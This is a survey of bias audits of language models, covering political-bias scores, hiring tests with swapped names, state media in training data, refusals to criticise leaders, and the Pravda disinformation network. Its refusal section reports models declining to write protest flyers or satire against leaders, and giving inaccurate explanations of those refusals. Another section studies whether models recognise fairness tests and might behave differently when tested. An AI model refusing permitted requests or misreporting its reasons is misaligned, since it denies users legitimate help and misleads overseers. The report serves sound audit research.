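OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five prompts, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative, with a neutral one in the middle. GPT-5 Thinking grades the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. The five grades are combined into a score from 0 to 1, where higher means more bias.

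OpenAI reports bias scores about 30% lower for its GPT-5 models than for earlier ones, and little bias on neutral or slightly slanted prompts. Charged liberal prompts had a stronger effect than charged conservative ones, whereas Törnberg and Schimmel found a larger effect from their conservative cue. These results don't contradict each other, because OpenAI scores how far answers depart from its standard of objectivity as prompts become more charged, while Törnberg and Schimmel measured how far survey answers moved towards a party.

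Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), published a month later, applies the audit-study design to 1,350 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair ask for the same kind of help from opposing political sides, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges whether the two answers are equally helpful. The share of even-handed results was:

| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
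| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

A model can do well on this test and still lean left on a questionnaire. It might write equally good essays for both parties but favour one when a user asks a neutral question. A model that agrees with every user could also score well, because it would treat both sides alike.

The ranking has other weaknesses. Anthropic ran Claude with the system prompt from its app but GPT-5 and Gemini without one, and acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably affect the results. Anthropic used GPT-5 as a judge only on a subsample of 250 prompts, where it agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92% of the time. Human raters in a similar evaluation agreed with one another 85% of the time. The choice of judge mattered most for Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring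 political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one answer was polite and neutral but did not do what the user asked.

Neither set of test prompts reproduces the mix that users send. Anthropic gave all its pairs equal weight and notes that an ideal test might weight topics by their importance in public debate. OpenAI added difficult prompts, but it also applied its grading method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic, from which it estimates that less than 0.01% of all responses show signs of political bias.

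This estimate uses data that outsiders lack, and it measures what users receive much more directly than a questionnaire does. But its denominator includes non-political requests, such as those for recipes or help with code. If one response in 1,000 concerned politics, as many as 10% of the political responses could be biased without the overall rate exceeding 0.01%. If one in 100 did, the limit would be 1%. The estimate also depends on the score at which a response counts as showing signs of bias, since even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as models of objectivity did not score zero.

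Companies can draw prompts at random from their own traffic, including long conversations and requests from users with stored memories. They can also see how often political subjects come up, in which countries and for which tasks. An outside auditor has to guess this from public logs or recruit volunteers. A company could narrow the gap by publishing the shares of political requests by topic, task and slant, without releasing any conversations. Outsiders could then use those shares as π(t) to calculate the overall lean from their own tests.

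## Hiring tests with swapped names

In a hiring test, two applications that differ only in the applicant's name should get the same decision. Political answers have no such simple standard of neutrality, so an auditor has to choose one and defend it. Economists tested human employers with swapped names long before anyone tested language models that way. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, some under distinctively White names and others under distinctively Black ones. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that their White names received 50% more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies. *Before a Human Reads the Name*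 (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that distinctively Black names lowered the employer contact rate in that study by 2.1 percentage points.

### What random assignment identifies

An employer who received the same résumé under two names would probably notice, so the researcher sends each résumé under only one. Let Y(W) be the employer's decision on a résumé if it carries a White name, and Y(B) the decision if it carries a Black name. The average effect of the name is

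effect = average of Y(W) − average of Y(B),

taken over all the résumés. The researcher sees only one of the two decisions for each résumé. But if chance decides which name goes on which résumé, the two groups of résumés are alike on average in education, experience and everything else. The difference between their callback rates is then an unbiased estimate of the effect.

An auditor of a language model can send both versions in separate conversations and see both decisions. An auditor who doesn't try every combination of name and application still has to balance the names across the applications. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, describe a side experiment in which they failed to do this. Their schedule tied certain names to certain applications, and Black names ended up on weaker ones. In the main experiment, the applications given Black names had averaged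 2.96 out of 5, and those given White names 3.39. Under one new wording of the instructions, Black names seemed to lose 0.32 points, but when the researchers compared names on the same applications, the effect of that wording on the racial gap was −0.01.

Even a perfectly balanced experiment identifies only the effect of the name, and names signal more than race or gender. First names go in and out of fashion, so they suggest an age. Some suggest a religion or a family history of migration, and Keita and colleagues cite research showing that names also convey education, income and citizenship. If a model scores "Lakisha" lower because it associates the name with poverty, the name has a real effect, but the experiment can't show that race caused the lower score. Using many names averages out the associations specific to each name, but not those shared by the whole group.

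Adding more cues to an application makes the applicant's identity clearer, but it also makes it harder to tell which cue caused an effect. Keita and colleagues made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés, which differed in name, title, pronouns and descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. All five models estimated higher salaries for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. For 300 résumés, the researchers also paired the male name line with the female-coded words and vice versa. Where the name line had a detectable effect, it accounted for about a third to three fifths of the gap, and the descriptive words accounted for the rest.

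Each version also listed affiliations meant to signal a racial or ethnic group. When the researchers asked four models to identify the group, they recognised Black, Hispanic, Asian and Arab versions at least 98.5% of the time but White versions only 8% of the time. For White versions, the models usually answered that they could not tell. A gap between Black and White versions may therefore partly reflect the difference between signalling a clear group identity and signalling none.

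### Early tests of GPT-3.5

In 2024 the Bloomberg journalists Leon Yin, Davey Alba and Leonardo Nicoletti tested GPT-3.5, then OpenAI's most widely used model. They asked it 1,000 times to rank résumés that differed only in name (FlowingData, 2024), and concluded that the results would fail benchmarks for job discrimination. For a financial analyst job, Asian American names came first 32% of the time and Black names most often came last (ZDNET). Names associated with Asian women and White men typically did better than others (The Business of Fashion).

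In *Refuting Bloomberg's analysis*, a post for the interview-practice company interviewing.io, Lerner disputed the finding of racial bias. She offered to retract her criticism of the results if the journalists had tested for statistical significance by a method other than the one she assumed. Chance can produce large gaps in a test like this. The four-fifths rule, a common US benchmark, flags a group whose selection rate is below 80% of the most successful group's. Suppose each ranking contains one candidate from each of eight groups and only first place counts as selection. An unbiased model would give each group about 125 first places in 1,000 rankings, but chance alone would put the lowest group below four fifths of the highest more than half the time. However, chance is a poor explanation for the analyst result. If the four racial groups had equal chances, each would come first 25% of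 the time, and 32% is about five standard errors above that.

For *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues obtained 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, each with a résumé and a video interview. They transcribed the interviews and made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders, choosing each name at random from 20 that strongly signalled the group. Eight models, including GPT-3.5, then rated the candidates from 1 to 5. The models generally rated women above men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates above White ones, by amounts the researchers call moderate. With GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the prompt, left out the interviews or replaced the district with a mostly White one in West Virginia.

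New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires a different calculation, comparing selection rates between groups of actual applicants. Those groups may differ in their qualifications, so a gap does not establish bias. When Gaebler and colleagues made this comparison, Black and Hispanic applicants did better than White ones if only the top rating counted as selection, and worse if the top two did, although the estimates were imprecise. Swapping names holds qualifications fixed, but it can miss discrimination through other details. When the researchers removed names and pronouns, the models could still infer race and gender accurately. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites similar evidence from nine models with public weights.

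### A selection gap and its standard error

Gao, Jiang and Yan, finance researchers in Hong Kong, asked 14 models to decide, yes or no, whether to give candidates a phone screen. (Zhenyu Gao is not the Gao who led the work on testing APIs.) Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles for entry-level US jobs. The profiles in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black name. GPT-3.5 said yes to only the White candidate in 953 pairs and to only the Black candidate in 443. It gave both candidates the same answer in the remaining pairs.

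Score each pair +1 if only the White candidate advances, −1 if only the Black candidate does, and 0 otherwise. The gap in selection rates is the average score:

gap = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 0.0212, or 2.12 percentage points.

The squared score is 1 in every pair where the decisions differ and 0 elsewhere, so the variance of the scores is the share of such pairs minus the square of the gap:

variance = 1,396/24,024 − 0.0212² = 0.0577.

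The standard error is √(0.0577/24,024), or 0.155 points, which gives a 95% interval from 1.82 to 2.43. With the same number of unrelated résumés in each group, the standard error would be about 0.26 points, so the auditor would need nearly three times as many for the same precision. The profiles came in sets of four pairs per job advertisement, which could have made the 95% interval too narrow, but Gao, Jiang and Yan got the same interval when they resampled whole advertisements.

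The gap looks larger in rejection rates than in selection rates. GPT-3.5 accepted 91% of candidates, rejecting about 10% of Black candidates and 8% of White ones. The ratio of the two selection rates is about 0.98, which easily passes the four-fifths rule, but the model rejected Black candidates roughly a quarter more often.

Most of the newer models either showed no clear gap or favoured Black and female candidates. A selection of the results, with gaps in percentage points and asterisks marking those that differ significantly from zero:

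| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12* | +1.92* |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61* | −1.85* |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.35 | −5.80* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70* | −0.41* |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −3.01* | −0.84* |
| Llama-3.3 70B | −0.16 | −0.53* |

Gao, Jiang and Yan describe this as a reversal between generations of models. But GPT-3.5 is the only model from 2023 in their sample, and Gaebler and colleagues had found that GPT-3.5 rated women and minority candidates higher when it assessed teachers.

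### Listing order and the form of the question

When a model compares candidates side by side, their order can affect its choice, which cannot happen with single applications. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 models a job description and two CVs from the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked who was better qualified. He used ten job descriptions for each of 70 professions and presented every pair of CVs twice, swapping the names the second time. In 30,690 valid answers, the models chose the candidate with the woman's name 56.9% of the time, and all 22 models chose her more often than the man. They also chose the candidate listed first in the prompt 63.5% of the time.

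The swap puts the woman first in one presentation and second in the other. Rozado's two totals therefore imply how often she won from each position. The table compares this with an imaginary model that has the same preference for the first candidate and none for either gender:

| | Woman chosen when listed first | Woman chosen when listed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gender preference | 63.5% | 36.5% | 50.0% |
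| Rozado's 22 models | 70.4% | 43.4% | 56.9% |

For the imaginary model, an auditor who always listed the same gender first would report a 27-point gap in favour of that gender. With Rozado's models, always listing women second would have reversed the finding, with men winning 56.6% of the comparisons. Swapping the order removes the position effect from the auditor's average, but the effect can still change the result for an employer who submits each shortlist only once.

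The preference for women almost disappeared when the models scored each CV alone from 1 to 10. Rozado reports on his blog that women averaged 8.65 and men 8.61, and that no single model showed a significant difference. The same model can produce both results because whole-number scores can hide a small preference. Suppose a model would score two candidates 8.6 and 8.7 if it could use decimals. In whole numbers both get a 9, but if the model has to choose one, the small difference can decide the outcome every time. A ranking that allows ties can also hide the difference, while one that forbids them can exaggerate it or let the order in which the CVs appear decide the ranking.

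With yes-or-no decisions, the gap also depends on how many candidates are close to the cut-off. Gao, Jiang and Yan set the temperature to zero, so the model gives whichever answer is more likely. At that setting, a name that raises the chance of "yes" from 49% to 51% changes the decision, but one that raises it from 70% to 90% does not.

The models' bias may also depend on the hiring question. In Gao, Jiang and Yan's test, GPT-4o-mini answered yes for women more often than for men, but in Keita and colleagues' experiment its salary estimates for White candidates averaged $899 higher on the male versions of their résumés. Part of that difference came from the descriptive words. But a model could also favour women when choosing whom to interview and still predict higher salaries for men, who are often paid more.

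### Realistic employers and résumés

Most of these tests gave the model little information about the employer. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) began with simple prompts that included an instruction not to discriminate, which kept racial and gender gaps close to zero. They then added a real company's name, location and a description of its culture. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash approved Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than White ones. The gap vanished when the models had to write out their reasoning before deciding, but it returned when the prompt also included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Across all the tests, gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points, and whenever added context produced a gap, it favoured Black and female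 candidates.

Removing the diversity language from Meta's description, an obvious possible cause, left the gaps about as large. The models' stated reasons didn't reveal the cause either. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the demographic signal changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Models with public weights also showed the effect when the signal was an alumni group instead of a name. They favoured candidates whose résumés listed a group from Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those listing Georgetown or Emory.

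Given these results, it is hard to describe a model's default hiring bias without saying how employers prompt it. Gao, Jiang and Yan gave the model only the company, job title, location and date, and asked for a one-word reply. Karvonen and Marks gave more information, but usually no detailed job description. Neither team sampled its prompts from those employers use, so Harvey and colleagues' objection to hypothetical prompts in dialect audits also applies here.

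Pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games, had found no legally worrying disparities when it pooled all its applicants. Fortune (2026) reported that a Stanford-led team challenged that conclusion after analysing 1,746 positions separately. Pymetrics' tool is not a language model, but a laboratory test that pools a language model's results across jobs could also hide opposite gaps in different jobs, just as an average slant can hide differences between groups of users.

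The results also depend on the résumés. Gaebler and colleagues used applications from real people, though they had to remove spouses, colleges and other details that might contradict the new names. Rozado had language models write his CVs, so the models judging them were reading text much like their own. He also notes that the candidates in each pair were closely matched. A name has the most influence when two candidates are otherwise equal, so the 56.9% figure applies better to close decisions than to ordinary ones, where one candidate may be clearly stronger.

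### Newer models and recognised tests

The most careful recent audit, by Vohra and Ravikiran, found much less bias. They tested three closed models (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro) and two with public weights (Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3) on applications for jobs, loans and urgent medical care. In an earlier study of charitable aid, Lukk had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran wanted to know whether this would carry over to the new fields. They combined 12 profiles per field with 40 names, asked for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings, and made 40,726 requests.

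None of the researchers' 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, Black names raised ratings by 0.047 points on a five-point scale (95% interval 0.002 to 0.092) and lowered the rate of "yes" decisions by 0.2 percentage points (the interval included zero). With extra data, the researchers could rule out any hiring penalty for Black names larger than 0.052 places in a ranking of four, which is smaller than the largest penalty Lukk had found for any group. For loans and medical care, the ranking tests were too imprecise to rule that out.

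A null result is informative only if the test would have detected a real effect. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by adding artificial gaps to the medical rankings. Their analysis measured an added gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but it could not distinguish gaps of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. Their prompts also named no company and set no strict hiring quota, so the null result does not contradict Karvonen and Marks. The models still favoured the first candidate in a list, by 0.11 places.

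The rankings also tested whether models detect the manipulation. In the transparent version, the model saw one profile four times under names from four racial groups. The models gave all four copies the same rank every time, and when asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases. They also tied the copies every time, and identified the request as a test just as often, when the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. Identical applications justify a tie, so these ties are not evidence that the models are fair or that they hid a bias because they recognised a test.

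Vohra and Ravikiran therefore took their ranking estimates from a disguised version, in which the four applications differed in quality and each racial group appeared equally often at every quality level and position. The models then mentioned a fairness test in only 2% of cases, and never when they saw a single application. Offering "a test of fairness" as a multiple-choice answer raised the figure for disguised rankings to 70%, but the figure was also 74% for rankings with no demographic comparison. Recognition is thus a serious problem for side-by-side tests with identical content but, on this evidence, a smaller one for tests that show one application at a time, such as those by Gaebler and colleagues and by Gao, Jiang and Yan.

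Results from one model are weak evidence of how its successors will behave. In Gao, Jiang and Yan's data, OpenAI's models moved from favouring White candidates to favouring Black ones and then to no clear gap, and two Llama models released four months apart differed by nearly three points. Keita and colleagues published in November 2026 but tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and other older models. None of these audits covers OpenAI's GPT-6 models or Claude Fable 5.2, so employers who use those models can't rely on the published figures.

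### The effect of a name and the origin of a bias

Bertrand and Mullainathan could show that employers responded to names, but not whether they did so out of hostility, beliefs about productivity or habit. Audits of language models have the same limit. Let G(h) be the gap between two groups of names for a model with training history h. An audit with swapped names estimates G(actual history). To attribute the gap to some part of the training, a researcher needs to know

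G(actual history) − G(same history without that part).

The audit provides only the first term. Testing more résumés makes that term more precise but leaves the second unknown. Two companies could produce the same gap in quite different ways, and their models would give identical results in the audit.

The disparities could have several causes. The models Rozado tested chose women more often in professions where more women work (a correlation of 0.48), which suggests that they had learned occupational patterns from pretraining text. But they also favoured women in male-dominated professions, which those patterns alone would not explain, and Rozado leaves the cause open. In the published version of their study, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), Gaebler and colleagues hypothesise that the disparities stem from post-training meant to correct biases. Gao,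 Jiang and Yan offer a similar explanation for the change between GPT-3.5 and later models, but successive releases differ in more than their post-training.

Access to a model's internals is of limited help in tracing a bias to a stage of training. Karvonen and Marks found directions in the activations of four models with public weights that corresponded to race and gender. When they shifted the activations to a neutral midpoint along those directions, the gaps usually fell below 1 point and never exceeded 2.5. This is good evidence that the models used internal representations of race and gender in their decisions. But a model could have learned those representations in pretraining and learned to favour one group only in post-training, or it could have learned both from the same text. The edit would reduce the gap in either case, so researchers have to compare versions of a model from before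 and after a stage of training to tell which happened.

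## State media in training data and pro-government answers

Commercial chatbots tend to describe the Chinese government more favourably in Chinese than in English. In *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues trace this difference to pretraining. They argue that governments that control the press fill the open web with favourable text, that AI companies collect this text as training data, and that the models pick up its slant. Nobody outside the companies can remove this text from a closed model's training data to see whether the slant disappears, so the researchers test the argument one step at a time, in six studies.

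### State-written text in open training data

China's Publicity Department sends newspapers scripts to print. Waight and colleagues took 530,694 articles that an earlier study had traced to such scripts. They added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They call both sets "state-coordinated media". Then they looked for wording from these articles in CulturaX, a public training dataset of web pages that includes 189 million documents in Chinese.

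They compared documents by the five-word sequences they share. If two documents contain n and m different sequences, each appearing once, and have s of them in common, their similarity is

similarity = s / √(n · m).

A news article with 400 sequences and a web page with 900 would need to share 120 sequences to reach the cut-off of 0.2. Two research assistants read pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86% of the pairs involved copying, from each other or from a common source, and the other judged that 95% did.

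About 3.1 million pages matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Pages about football or the weather matched at about that rate. Among pages that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the rate ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching pages came from a known government or news website, so most official wording reached the dataset through other sites.

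Waight and colleagues also report that matching documents outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to one. They identified the matching documents by their wording but the Wikipedia pages by web address, which misses Wikipedia text copied to other sites. When they matched Wikipedia by wording too, the ratio fell to about 12 to one.

This study establishes that state-written text is common in one public dataset. For closed models, the researchers needed indirect evidence.

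### What commercial models can recite

A model can sometimes continue a passage almost word for word if the passage appeared many times in its training data. Waight and colleagues selected 1,000 twenty-word phrases most distinctive of state-coordinated media, and about as many typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave five models the first ten words of each phrase, at a temperature of zero, and compared each model's ending with the real one.

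A phrase counted as memorized if the distance between the two endings was within a cut-off of 0.4. That distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one ending into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. Turning "kitten" into "sitting", for example, takes three changes, and "sitting" has seven letters, so the distance is 0.43, just over the cut-off.

The models (GPT-3.5 Instruct, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus) completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases. Each model completed state phrases at a rate at least as high as its rate for ordinary phrases. With a stricter cut-off of 0.2, the rates for state phrases fell by about half.

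Official Chinese is full of set formulas, so a model might guess an ending it had never seen. To check this, the researchers searched about 9.5 million CulturaX documents for the endings that followed each opening. Only one ending appeared for 44% of the ordinary phrases, compared with 6% of the state phrases. The state phrases were therefore harder to guess, yet the models completed them at least as often as the ordinary ones.

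The researchers also tried three-sentence passages picked at random from 6,499 scripted articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day. The five models produced 50 near-copies of 37 different passages, 26 of them from Claude 3 Opus. One passage was a 2015 notice of an interest-rate cut, which GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus completed with the correct new rates.

The models' ability to recite state-written text is good evidence that these closed models were trained on such text. It does not show which websites the text came from or how much of it there was. It also does not show that the text affected the models' opinions, since a model can recite a manifesto and still criticise it. Failure to recite the text would have been much weaker evidence that it was absent, because models memorise only a small part of their training data.

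### Adding state media to an open model

The third study is the only one of the six in which the researchers changed a model's training data, so it is the only direct test of cause and effect. They started with three copies of Llama 2 13B, whose original training data contained very little Chinese, and gave each copy extra pretraining on a different kind of Chinese text: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics from the same years, or general web pages from CulturaX that did not resemble state-coordinated media. Each copy then received the same post-training, mostly in English, to make it answer questions. GPT-4o compared each copy's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a Llama model that had received only the post-training.

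After training on 6,400 examples of scripted news (at most about 3.3 million tokens in total, at up to 512 per example), the model gave the more favourable answer to almost 80% of the questions when asked in Chinese. The other two sets of text also made the answers more favourable, but by less. After 64,000 examples, the researchers asked each model in Chinese whether China is an autocracy. The model trained on scripted news answered no and called China a democracy. The one trained on other state-controlled news also answered no, but described a hybrid system. The one trained on general web pages answered yes, as the original model had.

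The experiment shows that state-written news can produce this slant, and can do so more strongly than other Chinese news about similar events. The effect may not be the same size in commercial models, because Llama 2's training data contained little other Chinese text and the new material came last, when training tends to have a stronger effect. The 80% figure measures how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much. The researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B and reached the same conclusions.

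The slant spread to other languages, most strongly to traditional Chinese and Japanese and less to Korean. This order matches the number of tokens each language shares with simplified Chinese. English answers changed too, but less than Chinese ones. This suggested a test for closed models. If they had absorbed the same material, their answers should be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English.

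### The same questions in Chinese and English

To run that test, the researchers put political questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages. They translated the answers so that each pair was in one language, and nine research assistants chose the more favourable answer in each pair without knowing its original language. For 70 questions about China, the assistants chose the answer originally written in Chinese 75.3% of the time. For 191 questions about other subjects, they did so 52.8% of the time, close to chance. A general tendency towards positive answers in Chinese cannot explain the difference of 22.5 percentage points.

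With a separate set of questions and AI judges, all four models showed the same pattern:

| Model | Chinese-language answer judged more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

Each company's larger model had the wider gap. Questions about Britain and the United States produced no clear preference. Answers about Russia and North Korea were also often more favourable in Chinese, as one would expect if the models had learned from media sympathetic to both governments.

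The fifth study found the gap again using questions that people had typed themselves: 822 from the ChatGPT logs in WildChat and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All these questions mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, so the result applies to people who ask about them, not to Chinese-speaking users in general.

Like hiring tests that swap applicants' names, these audits change one feature, the language of the question, and show only that it affects the answer. The evidence linking this effect to state media comes from the first three studies.

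### Press freedom in 37 countries

If control of the press is the cause, the same gap should appear in other countries. For the sixth study, Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries other than China, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language, so that the local press has a large influence on what is written in that language. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus about 134 questions per country on its leaders and institutions, in both the national language and English. AI judges picked the more favourable answer.

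For countries with low scores on the World Press Freedom Index, the models' answers were more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. For countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar, or slightly more critical in the local language. This is a correlation between countries, and those with little press freedom differ from the rest in many other ways. Some of their languages, such as Turkmen and Tajik, have few speakers, so official sources may supply much of the available text.

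Waight and colleagues ran these audits between late 2023 and early 2025. One of them, Messing (2026), later repeated the main tests on current models with the group's help. He found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers in the local language across 38 countries. Every model he tested still answered more favourably about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, and newer models tended to have a wider gap. Readers can explore the results for each model on the companion site by Waight and colleagues.

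The newer models also memorized far more. Messing expected this because larger models memorize more of everything, and the rates did rise for ordinary web phrases too. The increase is therefore not evidence that state media make up a growing share of training data.

Messing also compared nine current models with one another in the same language. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English. Its developer is a Chinese company that has to follow Chinese rules on what models may say, so its answers are poor evidence about the effect of training data alone.

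### Other explanations for the language gap

The simplest alternative explanation is that models write more warmly in some languages than in others. The questions about other subjects make that unlikely for Chinese. In the study of 37 countries, the pattern appeared only for questions about the country where the language is spoken, not for questions about the United States or China. It also held when the comparison language was Spanish instead of English and, for every model except Claude 3 Sonnet, when it was Chinese.

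Even with these checks, English is not a neutral standard, because much English-language writing about China comes from foreign journalists and critics of its government. The audits measure the difference between a model's answers in two languages, so part of the skew could be in the English answers.

Post-training is a more serious rival explanation. A company might train its model carefully to discuss political criticism in English and spend much less effort on Chinese. The model's answers would then differ between the two languages even if the pretraining text were equally favourable to the government in both. Waight and colleagues' experiment gives some support to this explanation. When they translated the post-training examples for Llama into Chinese, the scripted news had a weaker effect. Outsiders do not know how much post-training OpenAI or Anthropic does in each language, but some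 comparisons of base models with their post-trained versions trace geopolitical bias to post-training. Both causes could also be at work if pretraining creates the slant and post-training removes it only in English.

The third possibility is that Chinese text reflects what Chinese people think. General web pages also made Llama more favourable to the government, even though the researchers had removed pages that resembled state media. Scripted news had a stronger effect, so state media seem to have an influence beyond that of ordinary opinion. But the two are hard to separate, since censors delete criticism from the Chinese web and state media can shape even sincere opinions.

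Waight and colleagues accept that none of the six studies is decisive alone, but argue that influence through training data best explains them all together. There is strong evidence that closed models were trained on state-written text and that such text can shift a model's answers. It is unknown how much of the gap in GPT-4o or Claude comes from this text.

### Refusals to criticise leaders

A slant can also appear as a refusal. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested whether models decline to criticise governments that punish criticism. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content moderation decisions. One of the ten models tested was Meta's, but the Board says the company had no role in the research.

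In March 2026 the Board's researchers sent seven kinds of request about authorities in ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising those in power. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States either have no such laws or rarely enforce them. For each place, the researchers named four targets, such as the leader or the government, and repeated every request five times. Across the models, they sent 14,000 requests and received 13,524 usable answers. They sent every request in English from an Australian internet address to the models' APIs, with the cloud providers' optional content filters turned off.

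Two of the requests asked for critical material, a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. The models refused these 34% of the time when the target was in a restrictive country and 14% when it was in a permissive one. Refusal rates for the other requests hardly differed. The models declined to give a yes-or-no political opinion 41% of the time for both groups of countries, and refused to justify or satirise violence 92% of the time for restrictive countries and 94% for permissive ones.

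The averages for critical material hide large differences between models:

| Model | Refusals, permissive countries | Refusals, restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The comparison used thousands of answers but covered only ten places. In the Board's statistical model, the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive countries as for permissive ones, with a 95% interval from 2.75 to 27. The legal explanation also fits Taiwan poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other permissive places, although Taiwan does not punish such criticism. The model may be reacting to the dispute with China rather than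 to any law.

Fortune (2026) presented these refusals and Waight and colleagues' results as two forms of a broader problem, but they may have different causes. Waight and colleagues found their effect by changing the language, and their account predicts a weaker effect in English, the only language the Board used. The Board says it cannot determine the cause of the refusals, and lists biases in training data, post-training and deliberate restrictions as possibilities.

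The Board warns that models' explanations of their own behaviour are unreliable. Gemini 3 Pro mentioned Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy when it refused to criticise the king. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said that it does not make protest material about any political leader, yet it produced all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles.

Some of the pattern in the answers looks like caution. Llama 4 Maverick refused every request for a flyer against Xi Jinping. But whenever it answered the question of whether to support an authority in a restrictive country, it said no, and nearly always cited human rights. If it had simply absorbed text favourable to these authorities, its answers should have been more favourable to them. Across all the models, when an answer said there was no good reason to protest, it mentioned risk 57% of the time for restrictive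 countries, compared with 12% for permissive ones.

### A test to separate absorbed text from caution

The Board's flyer request always placed the protest in the country of the leader being criticised, so a refusal could reflect either caution about protesters' safety or reluctance to criticise that leader. An auditor could separate these explanations by independently varying the protest's location and the leader being criticised.

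In a hypothetical example, a model refuses 60% of requests for a flyer against the Chinese government when the protest is in Beijing and 20% when it is in Brisbane. It refuses 10% of requests for a flyer against the British government when the protest is in Brisbane. Moving the protest from Beijing to Brisbane lowers the refusal rate by 40 points, and changing the government criticised lowers it by another 10. The 40-point drop would suggest that the model is responding to local law or safety risks. The 10-point drop could come from the model's training text or from a company's rule about particular governments.

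The auditor could also describe an invented kingdom that jails people for insulting the king, and then the same kingdom without that law. No state media exist for either, so a higher refusal rate for the first would have to come from something general the model had learned about such laws. The auditor could then request flyers praising a government as well as flyers criticising it. A cautious model might refuse both, while one that had absorbed the government's view should praise it readily and criticise it weakly. Repeating the requests in Thai or Chinese would test Waight and colleagues' account, which predicts a larger effect in the language of the state media.

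To find out whether a model learned its caution in pretraining or post-training, researchers would need to pretrain copies of one model with and without the state media, then post-train copies of each version with and without examples of refusing for legal reasons. Outside researchers can do this with small open models, but only Anthropic can do it with Claude and only Google with Gemini.

### The Pravda network

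Waight and colleagues believe that the influence they describe has so far been indirect and unintentional, though they did not test what governments intended. State outlets usually publish without a paywall, so companies collecting web text can reach their articles. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites based in Moscow, is a suspected case of deliberate influence. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network copies material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers instead of writing its own. It has 150 web domains and published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to an entry in the AI Incident Database. Few people read it, and The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of the sites.

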